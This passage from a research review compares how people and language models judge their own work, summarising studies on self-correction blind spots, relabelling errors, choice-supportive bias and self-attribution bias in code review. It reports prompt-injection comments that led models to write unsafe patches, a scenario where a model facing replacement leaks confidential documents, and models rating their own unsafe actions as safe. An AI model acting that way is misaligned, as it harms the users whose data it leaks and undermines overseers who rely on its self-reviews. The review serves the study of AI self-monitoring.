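which an experimenter could still mistake for a change of heart. Giving some students an appliance without letting them choose doesn't solve the problem, since a gift carries no information about what they prefer.

A better control is to have some people rate everything twice before they choose. The experimenter then sorts their ratings by the choice they later make. In the example, the student's second ratings would show the same spread, and the choice can't have caused it because she hasn't made it yet. Chen and Risen ran this comparison and found a spread in the ratings that came before the choice. Only spread beyond this baseline can count as an effect of choosing.

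Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) avoided the problem by making the choice meaningless. Participants rated holiday destinations, then believed they were choosing between pairs of them flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen showed only nonsense symbols, and the experimenters decided afterwards which destination to present as each person's choice, so the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. People still rated a destination higher once they believed they had picked it, but not when a computer had openly picked it for them. They had no private knowledge that could justify the higher rating, because there was no reason behind the choice.

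In a 2012 follow-up, Sharot and colleagues found that the effect was still present two and a half to three years later. The writers in Daneman and Stainton's study lost their disadvantage within two weeks, so time may improve people's ability to see the words on the page more than it weakens their attachment to a choice.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with designs that avoid Chen and Risen's objection, covering about 2,200 people. The average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, modest but clearly above zero. Choosing does seem to change liking, although Chen and Risen were right that the older experiments could not show this.

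The same objection applies to a programmer who chose one of two designs and later rates it above the other, since the programmer may have had good reasons for the choice.

### Programmers checking programs

Textbooks on software have long told programmers not to rely on testing their own work. In their 1995 conference paper *Experience in Software Inspection Techniques*, Brunskill and Samuel call it a "well-established psychological fact" that a second reader finds errors the programmer would miss. They cite Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) and Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). Their own study had 12 volunteers inspect small programs, but it didn't compare programmers checking their own code with other people checking it, or measure how many errors inspection catches. The results table lists 60% for inspection, but the researchers assumed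 that figure from past experience.

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program, using seven different methods. Individual results varied enormously, and on average people found only about a third of the 15 known errors. The most effective methods used pairs of people who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. None of the participants had written the program, so the experiment did not test whether people are worse at checking their own work. Most later experiments also had people check programs they had not written. A large one from the University of Maryland compared code reading with two kinds of testing, using 32 professional programmers, 42 advanced students and programs supplied by the researchers.

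The success of Myers's pairs does show why a second reader is useful even if authors are perfectly good judges. If each of two people finds a third of the errors, and their finds are independent, together they find

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

or about 56%. A manager who sees colleagues catch many bugs that the author missed might conclude that the author is biased, but any second person would have added something. Real pairs will usually gain less than this, because people tend to overlook the same things. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would produce.

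There is little direct experimental evidence that programmers miss more bugs in their own code than in other people's. An experiment could have programmers write code, then randomly assign each of them to review their own or a colleague's, but the results would be hard to interpret because the author has already been through the code once. Suppose a program starts with 20 mistakes and a careful reader notices half of them. The author fixes ten while writing. A colleague who reads the finished program might find five of the remaining ten, while the author finds only one or two, having already overlooked them all once. The colleague might do just as badly on a second reading, when only the mistakes he had overlooked were left, so the difference wouldn't by itself show a bias towards one's own work.

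A fair test would therefore compare the author with a colleague who has also reviewed the code before. The experimenter could avoid the problem by planting new bugs, as in the proofreading experiments, but would then miss the mistakes that come from the author's own misunderstanding of the task. Those are the mistakes that matter for a programmer who thinks Saturday is day 6.

### Errors missed, money spent and things liked

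The students in Staw's and Brehm's experiments had no faults to find. There is no correct amount of money to give a struggling division and no correct rating for a toaster, so these experiments can't show whether commitment makes people approve more faulty work. They are more relevant to what happens after a fault has been found. An author may see the problem clearly and still decide to keep the design, and a review that only counts the faults the author finds would miss this.

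The puzzles and the proofreading tasks do have right answers, but their results differ. People judged their own arguments poorly until the arguments seemed to come from someone who disagreed with them. People proofreading their own essays did worse than strangers in one experiment and at least as well in others. The results may differ largely because the puzzle errors came from the author's own reasoning, while an experimenter had added the errors in the essays. If so, a fresh reader should help most when the author has misunderstood the problem, and least when the finished work differs from what the author remembers writing.

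## Experiments that show a model its own error as someone else's

Trouche and colleagues had to exclude every participant who noticed the swapped arguments. This problem largely disappears with language models, which have no memory of writing a sentence once an experimenter has moved it into a user's message. Researchers have used this to compare how models treat the same mistake or answer when it is presented as their own and when it is presented as someone else's.

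### One error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use that knowledge. Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench to distinguish these two causes. One of its simplest questions is what 1 + 1 equals. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, "The answer is 3." In the example given, the model replies that this is incorrect and that the answer is 2. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3." as the start of the model's own reply. The model can continue from there, but in the example it adds nothing and ends its turn.

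Tsui used three sets of problems. The easiest has 286 trivial questions like this one. The next has 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions, in which GPT-4.1 changed one step so that the solution led to a wrong answer. The hardest has 448 maths problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. The main test covered 14 open models that answer without first writing out private reasoning. On average, they went on to reach the correct answer this often:

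| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own message | Own message, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, one step changed | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, real mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the success rate for errors in the model's own message divided by the success rate for errors in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message and 42.7% of those in its own, so its blind spot on these questions was

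1 − 0.427 / 0.997 ≈ 0.57

A score of 0% means that the model corrects its own errors as often as the same errors shown as someone else's, and a score of 100% means that it corrects none of its own. The 14 open models averaged 64.5%. Across all three sets of problems, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5%.

The blind-spot score is a ratio, so it can be high even when the gap between the two correction rates is small. On the harder maths, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a score of 89% from a gap of only 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 has a lower score on the trivial questions, although its gap is 57 points. Models also vary widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own message, while two Qwen3 models corrected fewer than 1%.

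When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer and let it continue, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%, to roughly 7% (last column of the table). "Wait" contains no information about where the error is or how to fix it, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

But "Wait" hints that there is an error, and in this test there always is one. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model could get them right just by reversing its answer. The maths problems are a better test, because a model that rejects the wrong answer still has to find the right one. But even those results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

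The two versions also differ in whether the model has to reply. It must write something after a user's message, but it can stop after its own finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from that of apparent authorship, and so makes claims about a message's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Neither version includes a request to check the work, so the 64.5% is the rate at which models fail to correct themselves unprompted. A model might do much better when a developer asks for a review.

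### Inside the model, and on its real mistakes

Tsui also looked for the effect of the message's role inside two smaller models. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers. Tsui calculated the average difference between these lists when the same errors appeared in the model's own message and in the user's message. When Tsui subtracted a multiple of this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own message, the model treated the error more like a user's. On the school maths problems, its success rate rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, against 65.2% for errors in a user's message. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The message's role therefore affects correction, but this adjustment closed less than half of the gap.

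The word "Wait" hardly moved the lists in this direction, although it helped the same model a great deal. There seem to be at least two ways to prompt a correction, only one of which makes the error look like a user's.

Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, nearly all on subjects other than maths. The model's success rate on errors in its own school maths solutions rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Examples from other subjects are unlikely to have taught it much arithmetic, so the result supports the idea that ordinary training examples contain too few corrections for models to learn the habit of correcting themselves.

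The effect was much smaller on mistakes the models had made themselves. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The models may not have known the right answers to most of the rest. A planted error is usually one the model could have avoided, but many of its real errors come from gaps in its knowledge, and presenting those as a user's won't help the model correct them.

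Even this small improvement may not come entirely from the change of message. The test includes only errors that the model had failed to correct, so the starting rate is zero, and a second attempt in its own message might also have fixed a few. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a product of the experimental design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

### The same claim under a new label

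Chen and colleagues tested models after telling them to look for mistakes. In a typical maths problem, the model worked through several steps in a block marked as its own thoughts. The researchers then inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as another of the model's thoughts, and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the problems in which it failed to correct the false step. They then asked it to audit its reasoning, and to find and correct any wrong intermediate result before giving a final answer.

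In the baseline, the model gets only this request. In the other conditions, the experimenters first add an exact copy of the false claim in a new message. The copy appears as a user's message (with or without "Wait" in front), a calculator's output, or a system message labeled "memory". The original claim stays in the model's reasoning, so the claim now appears twice. Another model then judges whether the reply explicitly says the claim is wrong.

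Chen and colleagues ran this experiment with 12 combinations of model and task, using 30 problems for each. In 10 combinations, at least one of the new messages raised the rate of explicit corrections by a statistically significant amount. The largest rise in each of the 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine remained significant after the researchers adjusted for making 48 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 named the false claim in 53% of the maths problems when it got only the audit request and in 93% when the claim also appeared in a user's message.

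The best label varied by task. On maths, Llama-3.3-70B never named the false claim in the baseline. It named the claim 87% of the time when the copy had the "memory" label, but only 3% of the time when the copy looked like calculator output. On logic puzzles, presenting the copy as a plain user message worked best for the same model, raising the rate from zero to 93%.

Repetition alone might have drawn attention to the claim. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts instead of a new message. The rate rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. With the "memory" label, it reached 70%.

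General warnings didn't help much either. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the model named the false claim only 3.3% of the time, and when told that the arithmetic might be wrong, it never did. It named the claim 23.3% of the time when told to restate its intermediate results and then verify them. Developers may therefore gain little by simply telling a model to distrust its own work.

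Other tests on Qwen2.5-72B suggest that the source of the claim is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of setting the copy apart:

| How the false claim appeared again | Named as wrong |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% |
| In the model's own thoughts | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, with no role | 33.3% |
| In meaningless tags, with no role | 40.0% |
| In a user's message | 43.3% |
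| In a system message, with a nonsense label | 30.0% |
| In a system message, with the label "memory" | 70.0% |

Putting the claim in a user's message worked barely better than putting it in meaningless tags. Putting it in the system message worked well only with a suitable label, and "retrieved" did nearly as well as "memory". For this model and task, much of the improvement seems to come from separating the claim from the surrounding reasoning and giving it a name the model can refer to. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that the model needs to treat the claim as a distinct object, but it weakens their stronger conclusion that the role label matters most.

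The advantage of the "memory" label also varied with the wording of the audit request, from 7 to 53 points across five versions. It was smallest when the model was told to point out any wrong value by name, though with 30 problems this could be chance.

### Naming an error without changing the answer

A model can also ignore a false step and work out the correct answer again. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the final answers of the two largest open models on maths:

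| False claim repeated as | Qwen2.5-72B: named error | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama-3.3-70B: named error | Llama-3.3-70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| "Memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final-answer accuracy was statistically significant. Llama got the most answers right when it almost never named the error, and the fewest when it named the error most often. With only 30 problems per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. Relabelling has a large effect on whether the model reports the error, but there is no good evidence that it improves the model's answers.

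Reporting the error still matters in a review, though it would not matter to someone who only wants the answer to a maths problem. Suppose a model wrote a patch that depends on 5 × 16 being 96. If the developer asks for a check and the model mentions that the product is 80 without saying that the patch uses 96, the developer may merge the patch.

However, the experimenters had a large advantage over a developer because they knew which claim was false and could copy it out, which also showed the model where to look. A developer who already knew which claim was wrong would have little need for the review. Chen and colleagues say that in practice another method would have to find suspicious claims first, such as solving the problem several times and looking for disagreements.

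### Showing or hiding the first answer

Researchers planted most of the errors in these experiments, and all of the claims were wrong. Kumaran and colleagues instead used the model's own answers, some right and some wrong. The details below come from the 2025 preprint of their study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published.

One of their questions asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. The model, usually Gemma 3 12B, picks one, and the experimenters record how much probability it gave to each. They then start a new prompt with the same question, followed by a message from the model that either shows its real answer, such as "My answer is b", or hides it with "My answer is xx". Next, the user describes another model that is right, say, 70% of the time, shows or hides that model's answer, and tells the first model that it can change its own.

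The experimenters made up the other model, so they could choose whether its advice agreed or disagreed and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They asked Gemma 36 versions of each of 2,000 questions.

Overall, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, but these rates varied widely with the advice it received. When its answer was visible and it received no advice, Gemma never changed it. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma changed it 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

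Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 0.14 for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because they had no access to its probabilities.

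Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the models were just copying the answer they saw. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own only 8.8%, so it must have been reading the question again. The test is less informative about hard questions, where the model can't reliably tell that the visible answer is wrong and might rely on it more.

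The bias doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to give text in the context more weight than what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them, with their latitudes, in the prompt, so Gemma had both the facts and its earlier answer in context. It still changed its answer less often when the earlier one was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%), and the bias was about as large as before.

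The effect of showing Gemma its first answer disappeared when the experimenters told it that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling a model who wrote a patch hardly affected its ratings. The wording may be one reason, because Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited it to change that model's answer. Either statement could have weakened the answer's influence, whoever had given it. Choosing between two latitudes is also very different from rating a patch, so the results for one task may not apply to the other.

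### Too much weight on contrary advice

Gemma was stubborn about an answer it could see, but it also gave in too easily to contradiction. Suppose it is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

That is a fall of 17 points, and b is still the better choice. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would leave Gemma only 37% confident in b, so it would switch to the answer that is probably wrong. Advice that agreed with Gemma had only 1.1 times the effect it should have had. When the answer was visible, contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the confidence Gemma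 gained from seeing its answer.

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's initial answer, and that answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. A developer who asks "are you sure this isn't wrong?" may therefore get an admission of error that is only weak evidence that the patch is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they point out that ordinary deference should also have made Gemma give too much weight to advice that agreed with it.

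### Worse judgment or fewer changes of mind

Changing an answer less often isn't always a sign of worse judgment. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and it got no advice, it had no new information for its second attempt. Kumaran and colleagues attribute its changes of answer in this case to randomness in how it chooses words and to small differences in the prompt. If the second answer is another draw from the same probabilities, it will be right as often as the first, so keeping the visible answer doesn't lower accuracy.

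The rise in confidence is better evidence of poor judgment, because it occurred even when Gemma had received no advice to justify it. A reviewer with this problem would approve too much work at a fixed pass mark. A stricter mark could correct this if confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, but an average can't show whether it does.

Hiding the answer did not always make Gemma's confidence more accurate, either. After contrary advice, its confidence was 30 points too low with the answer hidden but only 9 points too high with it visible, because its bias toward its own answer partly offset its overreaction to the advice. The same was not true of GPT-4o, whose confidence was still 25 points too low when it could see its answer.

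The other two experiments, by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, have the opposite limitation because they reward change. Every claim they presented in another message was wrong, so a model could do well by becoming more critical of everything. Trouche and colleagues' experiment on people also included valid arguments, so it could show that participants became more discerning as well as stricter.

Suppose a model's work contains 90 correct steps and 10 wrong ones. When the work is presented as its own, the model flags 2 of the wrong steps and 1 of the correct ones. When the same work is presented as someone else's, it flags 7 wrong steps and 15 correct ones. A test that contained only errors would show its success rate rising from 20% to 70%. But a developer would have 22 warnings to check, 15 of them false. That tradeoff would be reasonable if missed errors did serious harm, but not if the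 developer soon learned to ignore the warnings.

Relabeling a model's claims as someone else's may also lead it to reject correct ones. Song describes earlier research in which models asked to correct themselves changed some right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues identify the missing test, which is to relabel correct claims and count how many the model rejects. Until someone runs it, their result shows that a new label makes models report more errors, but not that it makes them better at telling right from wrong.

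### Models that reason first

In Tsui's tests, models that reason before they answer did much better on planted errors. Their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. When it was negative, they corrected their own errors more often than a user's. Qwen3-14B, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own message with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised recovery to 86.8%.

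Chen and colleagues found no effect in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. It named the false claim in all 57 trials, including those with only the audit request, so a new label could not improve its score. But they ran only 10 to 13 trials per condition, and other reasoning models had more room to improve. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, named the false claim in 53% of problems after the audit request alone and in 83% when the copy had the "memory" label. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, o1-preview still stuck to its earlier answers when it could see them. Reasoning seems to help models recover from planted arithmetic mistakes more reliably than it stops them from favoring their own earlier answers.

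The models in all three studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to models from late 2026. Tsui's main test is also hard to repeat on many commercial models, because the experimenter must write the start of the model's reply. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses the original figures as the starting point for a mathematical theory of how errors spread through a model's output. Song cites the blind spot as a reason to review work in a new session, where the model sees the work as someone else's text, but did not measure it directly. Chen and colleagues have released their code and a set of test problems so that others can repeat the relabelling experiment on newer models.

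## Experiments on models rating their own code and actions

Unlike the models in the relabelling experiments, a coding agent that checks its own patch wrote the patch itself, and the patch may be sound. Khullar and colleagues tested models in this position and found that a model often rates a patch or an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model produced it. They call this self-attribution bias.

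### Patches, planted comments and leaked documents

The models rated patches in a new context (the baseline), in the same turn as the patch, or in the turn after it. All three layouts used the same correctness scale, on which a 3 or 4 means the patch would fail most tests and a 9 or 10 means it should pass them all.

The paper gives the number of models as ten but names eleven: three Claude models, six from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The newest models are from August 2025.

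For the correctness test, Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, each with tests for checking a patch. They chose problems that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated it, and the tests showed which patches worked.

For the code safety test, the researchers planted comments in the same projects, disguised as notes from the maintainers. The comments encouraged unsafe code, such as database queries that let an attacker insert commands. This is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, then asked the model to rate the security risk from 0 to 10 or to say whether the project should accept the patch.

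Two more tests involved actions on a computer. In one, the researchers supplied the actions for 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In the other, the model rated the risk of an action it had chosen itself. This test used scenarios Lynch and colleagues built in 2025, in which a model handles a company's email, faces the threat of replacement, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

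### Faulty patches gain the most

When the model rated patches in a new context, its AUROC was 0.99, which means it scored the faulty patch higher in about 1 of every 100 pairs of sound and faulty patches. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn layout (about 8 in 100 pairs) and 0.89 in the same-turn layout (about 11 in 100).

A misconception about the code can't explain the fall, because the model could tell its own sound patches from its faulty ones in a new context. Scores rose more for faulty patches than for sound ones, so the two groups' scores moved closer together instead of rising equally.

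A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 may sound small, but it can be costly. Suppose the scores of sound and faulty patches follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how many faulty patches get through at any pass mark:

| Layout | AUROC | Faulty patches approved at a mark that approves 90% of sound ones | Sound patches approved at a mark that approves 2% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
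| New context | 0.99 | 2% | 89% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 24% | 47% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 33% | 37% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the table shows why this kind of inflation does more harm than general leniency. A developer could cancel out general leniency by raising the pass mark. With this kind of inflation, raising the mark enough to bring false acceptance back down to 2% also rejects more than half of the sound patches.

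In one of the code safety settings, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the layout implied that it was their own. Every patch in this test was unsafe, so every approval was a mistake, and the test can't show whether the models would also have approved more safe patches. How much the fivefold rise matters in practice depends on how often the models approve such patches in a new context.

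The largest shifts came from the email scenarios. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. A system that blocks any action rated 7 or higher would block the disclosure in the first case and allow it in the second. Such reversals were rare, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, so random variation doesn't explain them.

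The baseline ratings may not have been good across all the models. A commenter on a post by Khullar and colleagues noticed that nearly all the other models gave GPT-5's patches lower average scores than GPT-5-nano's, although GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model. Raters that could reliably tell sound patches from faulty ones would probably have scored GPT-5's higher, so the 0.99 figure may not hold for every combination of rater and author. As the commenter said, this doesn't undermine the comparison between layouts.

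### Why tests on other models' patches miss the effect

Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches. The layout had the largest effect when the rater had written the patch, and often had no effect when another model had written it. In the correctness test, the AUROC for another model's patches stayed at 0.99 even when those patches appeared in the rater's own message.

The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. One passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. If the caption is right, both the rater and the authorship changed between conditions. The comparison between layouts is safer evidence because it keeps the rater and the patches the same.

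The results for other models' patches help to rule out two simpler explanations. Another commenter asked whether the bias might come from having the patch in the context twice, but then other models' patches should have benefited from the same layout. The baseline request might also have sounded harsher than the follow-up question, but that should have affected all the patches too.

The bias can depend on who wrote the patch only if a model processes its own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found such a difference by measuring entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem plausible. Llama 3.1 70B read replies to 20 prompts, some its own and some by four other models. Its predictions were more certain when it read its own replies, especially when they appeared in an assistant message.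 The other four models showed the same pattern with their own text. A version of Llama without assistant training did not, and the effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

G. and Lindsey didn't ask for ratings, so their results don't show that this recognition causes leniency. Recognition alone is unlikely to be enough, because Llama's predictions were also more certain when its own text was in a user's message, and Khullar and colleagues found little sign that models favoured their own patches there. Leniency seems to require that the text be familiar and that it appear in the model's own message, and a test on other models' patches meets only the second condition.

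A pass mark chosen by testing on other models' patches can therefore fail badly in use. Suppose a mark approves 90% of the sound patches and 2% of the faulty ones in that test. Based on the bell-curve figures above, the same mark would approve between a quarter and a third of the faulty patches when the agent reviewed its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them. Only a test on the agent's own patches would reveal the problem.

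The simplest remedy is to have the model review the patch in a new context. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, which is easy to build and cheaper to run because it reuses earlier computation. Research on "confessions", in which a model reports on its own behaviour after finishing a task, often uses this format too. A researcher who works on confessions concluded from models' ratings that they go easier on themselves in this format.

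### Authorship in words and in the layout

When the patch was in a user's message, each model's average risk rating typically varied by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt said that the rater had written the patch, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Yet when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its earlier answer had come from another model, Gemma was no longer reluctant to change it.

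The prompts explain much of this apparent conflict. Kumaran and colleagues left the answer in Gemma's own message and had the user's next message say that another model had provided it. Khullar and colleagues changed the stated author only when the patch was in a user's message. The two studies therefore tested different combinations:

| Task | Where the work appears | Stated author | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
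| Rating a patch | User's message | The rater, another model or nobody | Little |
| Rating a patch | Rater's own message | Nobody | Often large |
| Choosing a latitude | Model's own message | The model | Large |
| Choosing a latitude | Model's own message | Another model | None found |

On this evidence, saying "you wrote this" about text in a user's message doesn't create the bias, but saying "another model wrote this" about text in the model's own message can remove it. The second result may not extend to patches. Gemma's answer was a single letter, which any model could have written, so only the layout and the stated author could indicate where it came from. A patch contains much more that its author might find familiar. The experiment still missing is one that leaves a model's patch in its own message and says that another model wrote it.

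The distinction also matters for system cards, the reports developers publish about their new models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. It was larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents and found that neither rated its own company's code more favourably.

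These results are encouraging, but they don't show that self-attribution bias has gone away. Anthropic's test changes the stated author, which made little difference to the older models either. The other test is about which company the code comes from, not whether the reviewer has just written it. A model could do well on both tests and still be too lenient towards a patch in its own previous message.

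### Whether more reasoning removes the bias

Khullar and colleagues varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the code safety test, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. But the models Tsui tested recovered from far more of the planted errors when they reasoned first.

One likely reason is that reasoning helps more with checking an answer than with rating risk. A model that works out 5 × 16 again gets 80, which plainly contradicts a planted 96. No such calculation shows whether an unsafe database query deserves a 4 or an 8 for risk, so more reasoning may only produce more arguments for the score the model was already going to give. Another difference is that Tsui planted most of the errors, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was rating code it had written after following bad advice.

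But the bias also affects questions with definite answers, such as whether a patch passes its tests. The fall in AUROC occurred on that question, apparently with GPT-5, a reasoning model. Another reasoning model, o1-preview, also stuck to its visible answers about latitudes. Reasoning probably helps most when it leads the model to redo the work and get a result it can compare with the first. If so, a developer might gain more by asking an agent to trace its code on a particular input than by giving it a larger reasoning budget, though none of these studies compared the two.

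In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. Khullar and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning made the test less on-policy, because they removed the private reasoning before asking for the rating. The more a model had reasoned, the less the later conversation resembled the one in which it wrote the patch. If they are right, the weaker bias is a side effect of the method, not a sign of better judgment. The budget test also covered only one model and only unsafe code, so we can't use it to judge whether reasoning helps a model separate good patches from bad ones.

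### Selected cases and reversed results

The researchers chose cases where a bias would matter, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary work. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve and kept only the patches that had followed a planted comment. In the computer scenarios, they also left out cases where the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. The models in those cases may have been the most critical of the action, so excluding them could make the average bias look larger.

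Another weakness of the computer scenarios is that the model rates an action it might take in the baseline, but one it has apparently taken in the other layouts. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Some of that difference could come from judging a completed action instead of a proposed one, regardless of who took it.

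One flaw may instead have led the study to understate the bias. In describing the study's limits, Khullar and colleagues say that the patches in the same-turn layout came from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating. This conflicts with their main account, in which the model writes and rates the patch in a single reply. If the patches did come from separate runs, the test was not fully on-policy.

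The bias was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when models rated essays and answers that they had not written. When rating the harmfulness of essays about ethical dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient if the layout implied that the essay was its own, but Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. Seven of the ten models in this comparison were harsher on average. The paper also reports that shifts in the model's own favour were more common, which is consistent with those averages only if the harsher shifts were larger. These results are a poor basis for assuming that every model is lenient toward anything in its own message.

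Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a more consistent effect in question answering. They showed six open models an exam question and an answer, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's own message. For GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

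The study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is the closest thing to a later replication. It differs importantly from the patch experiments because it presented all four options for each question in turn, so most of the answers in the model's own message were not ones it would have chosen. The effect was still large, although Khullar and colleagues found that it often disappeared when other models had written the patches. The likely reason is again that a one-letter answer doesn't show who wrote it. The wording may also have contributed, since the researchers referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other when they asked for a percentage.

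The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are also better evidence of leniency than of lost discrimination. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's own. Any general rise in confidence would push these totals further above 100%. The rise looked broadly similar for right and wrong answers, although some wrong answers went from almost no confidence to as much as 60%. They did not measure how well the models ranked right answers above wrong ones, so the loss of discrimination in the patch experiment still needs a direct replication.

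None of these studies tested a long agent run. Khullar and colleagues used conversations of only a few messages, with no failed attempts and no summaries replacing earlier text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found no consistent change in models' preference for their own medical conversations as these grew from two turns to eight, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. Much of what the agent reads is tool output it didn't write, and G. and Lindsey don't know how well a model recognizes its own text in such a mixture. The bias might weaken if the model's code keeps failing tests, or grow if the model has repeatedly explained why its approach is right.

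## Experiments comparing the same session with a fresh one

Few experiments directly compare reviewing work in the same session with reviewing it in a fresh one. People who recommend a new session often cite research on self-correction instead, which addresses the slightly different question of whether a model's answer gets better or worse after the model reviews it.

### Second answers that are worse than the first

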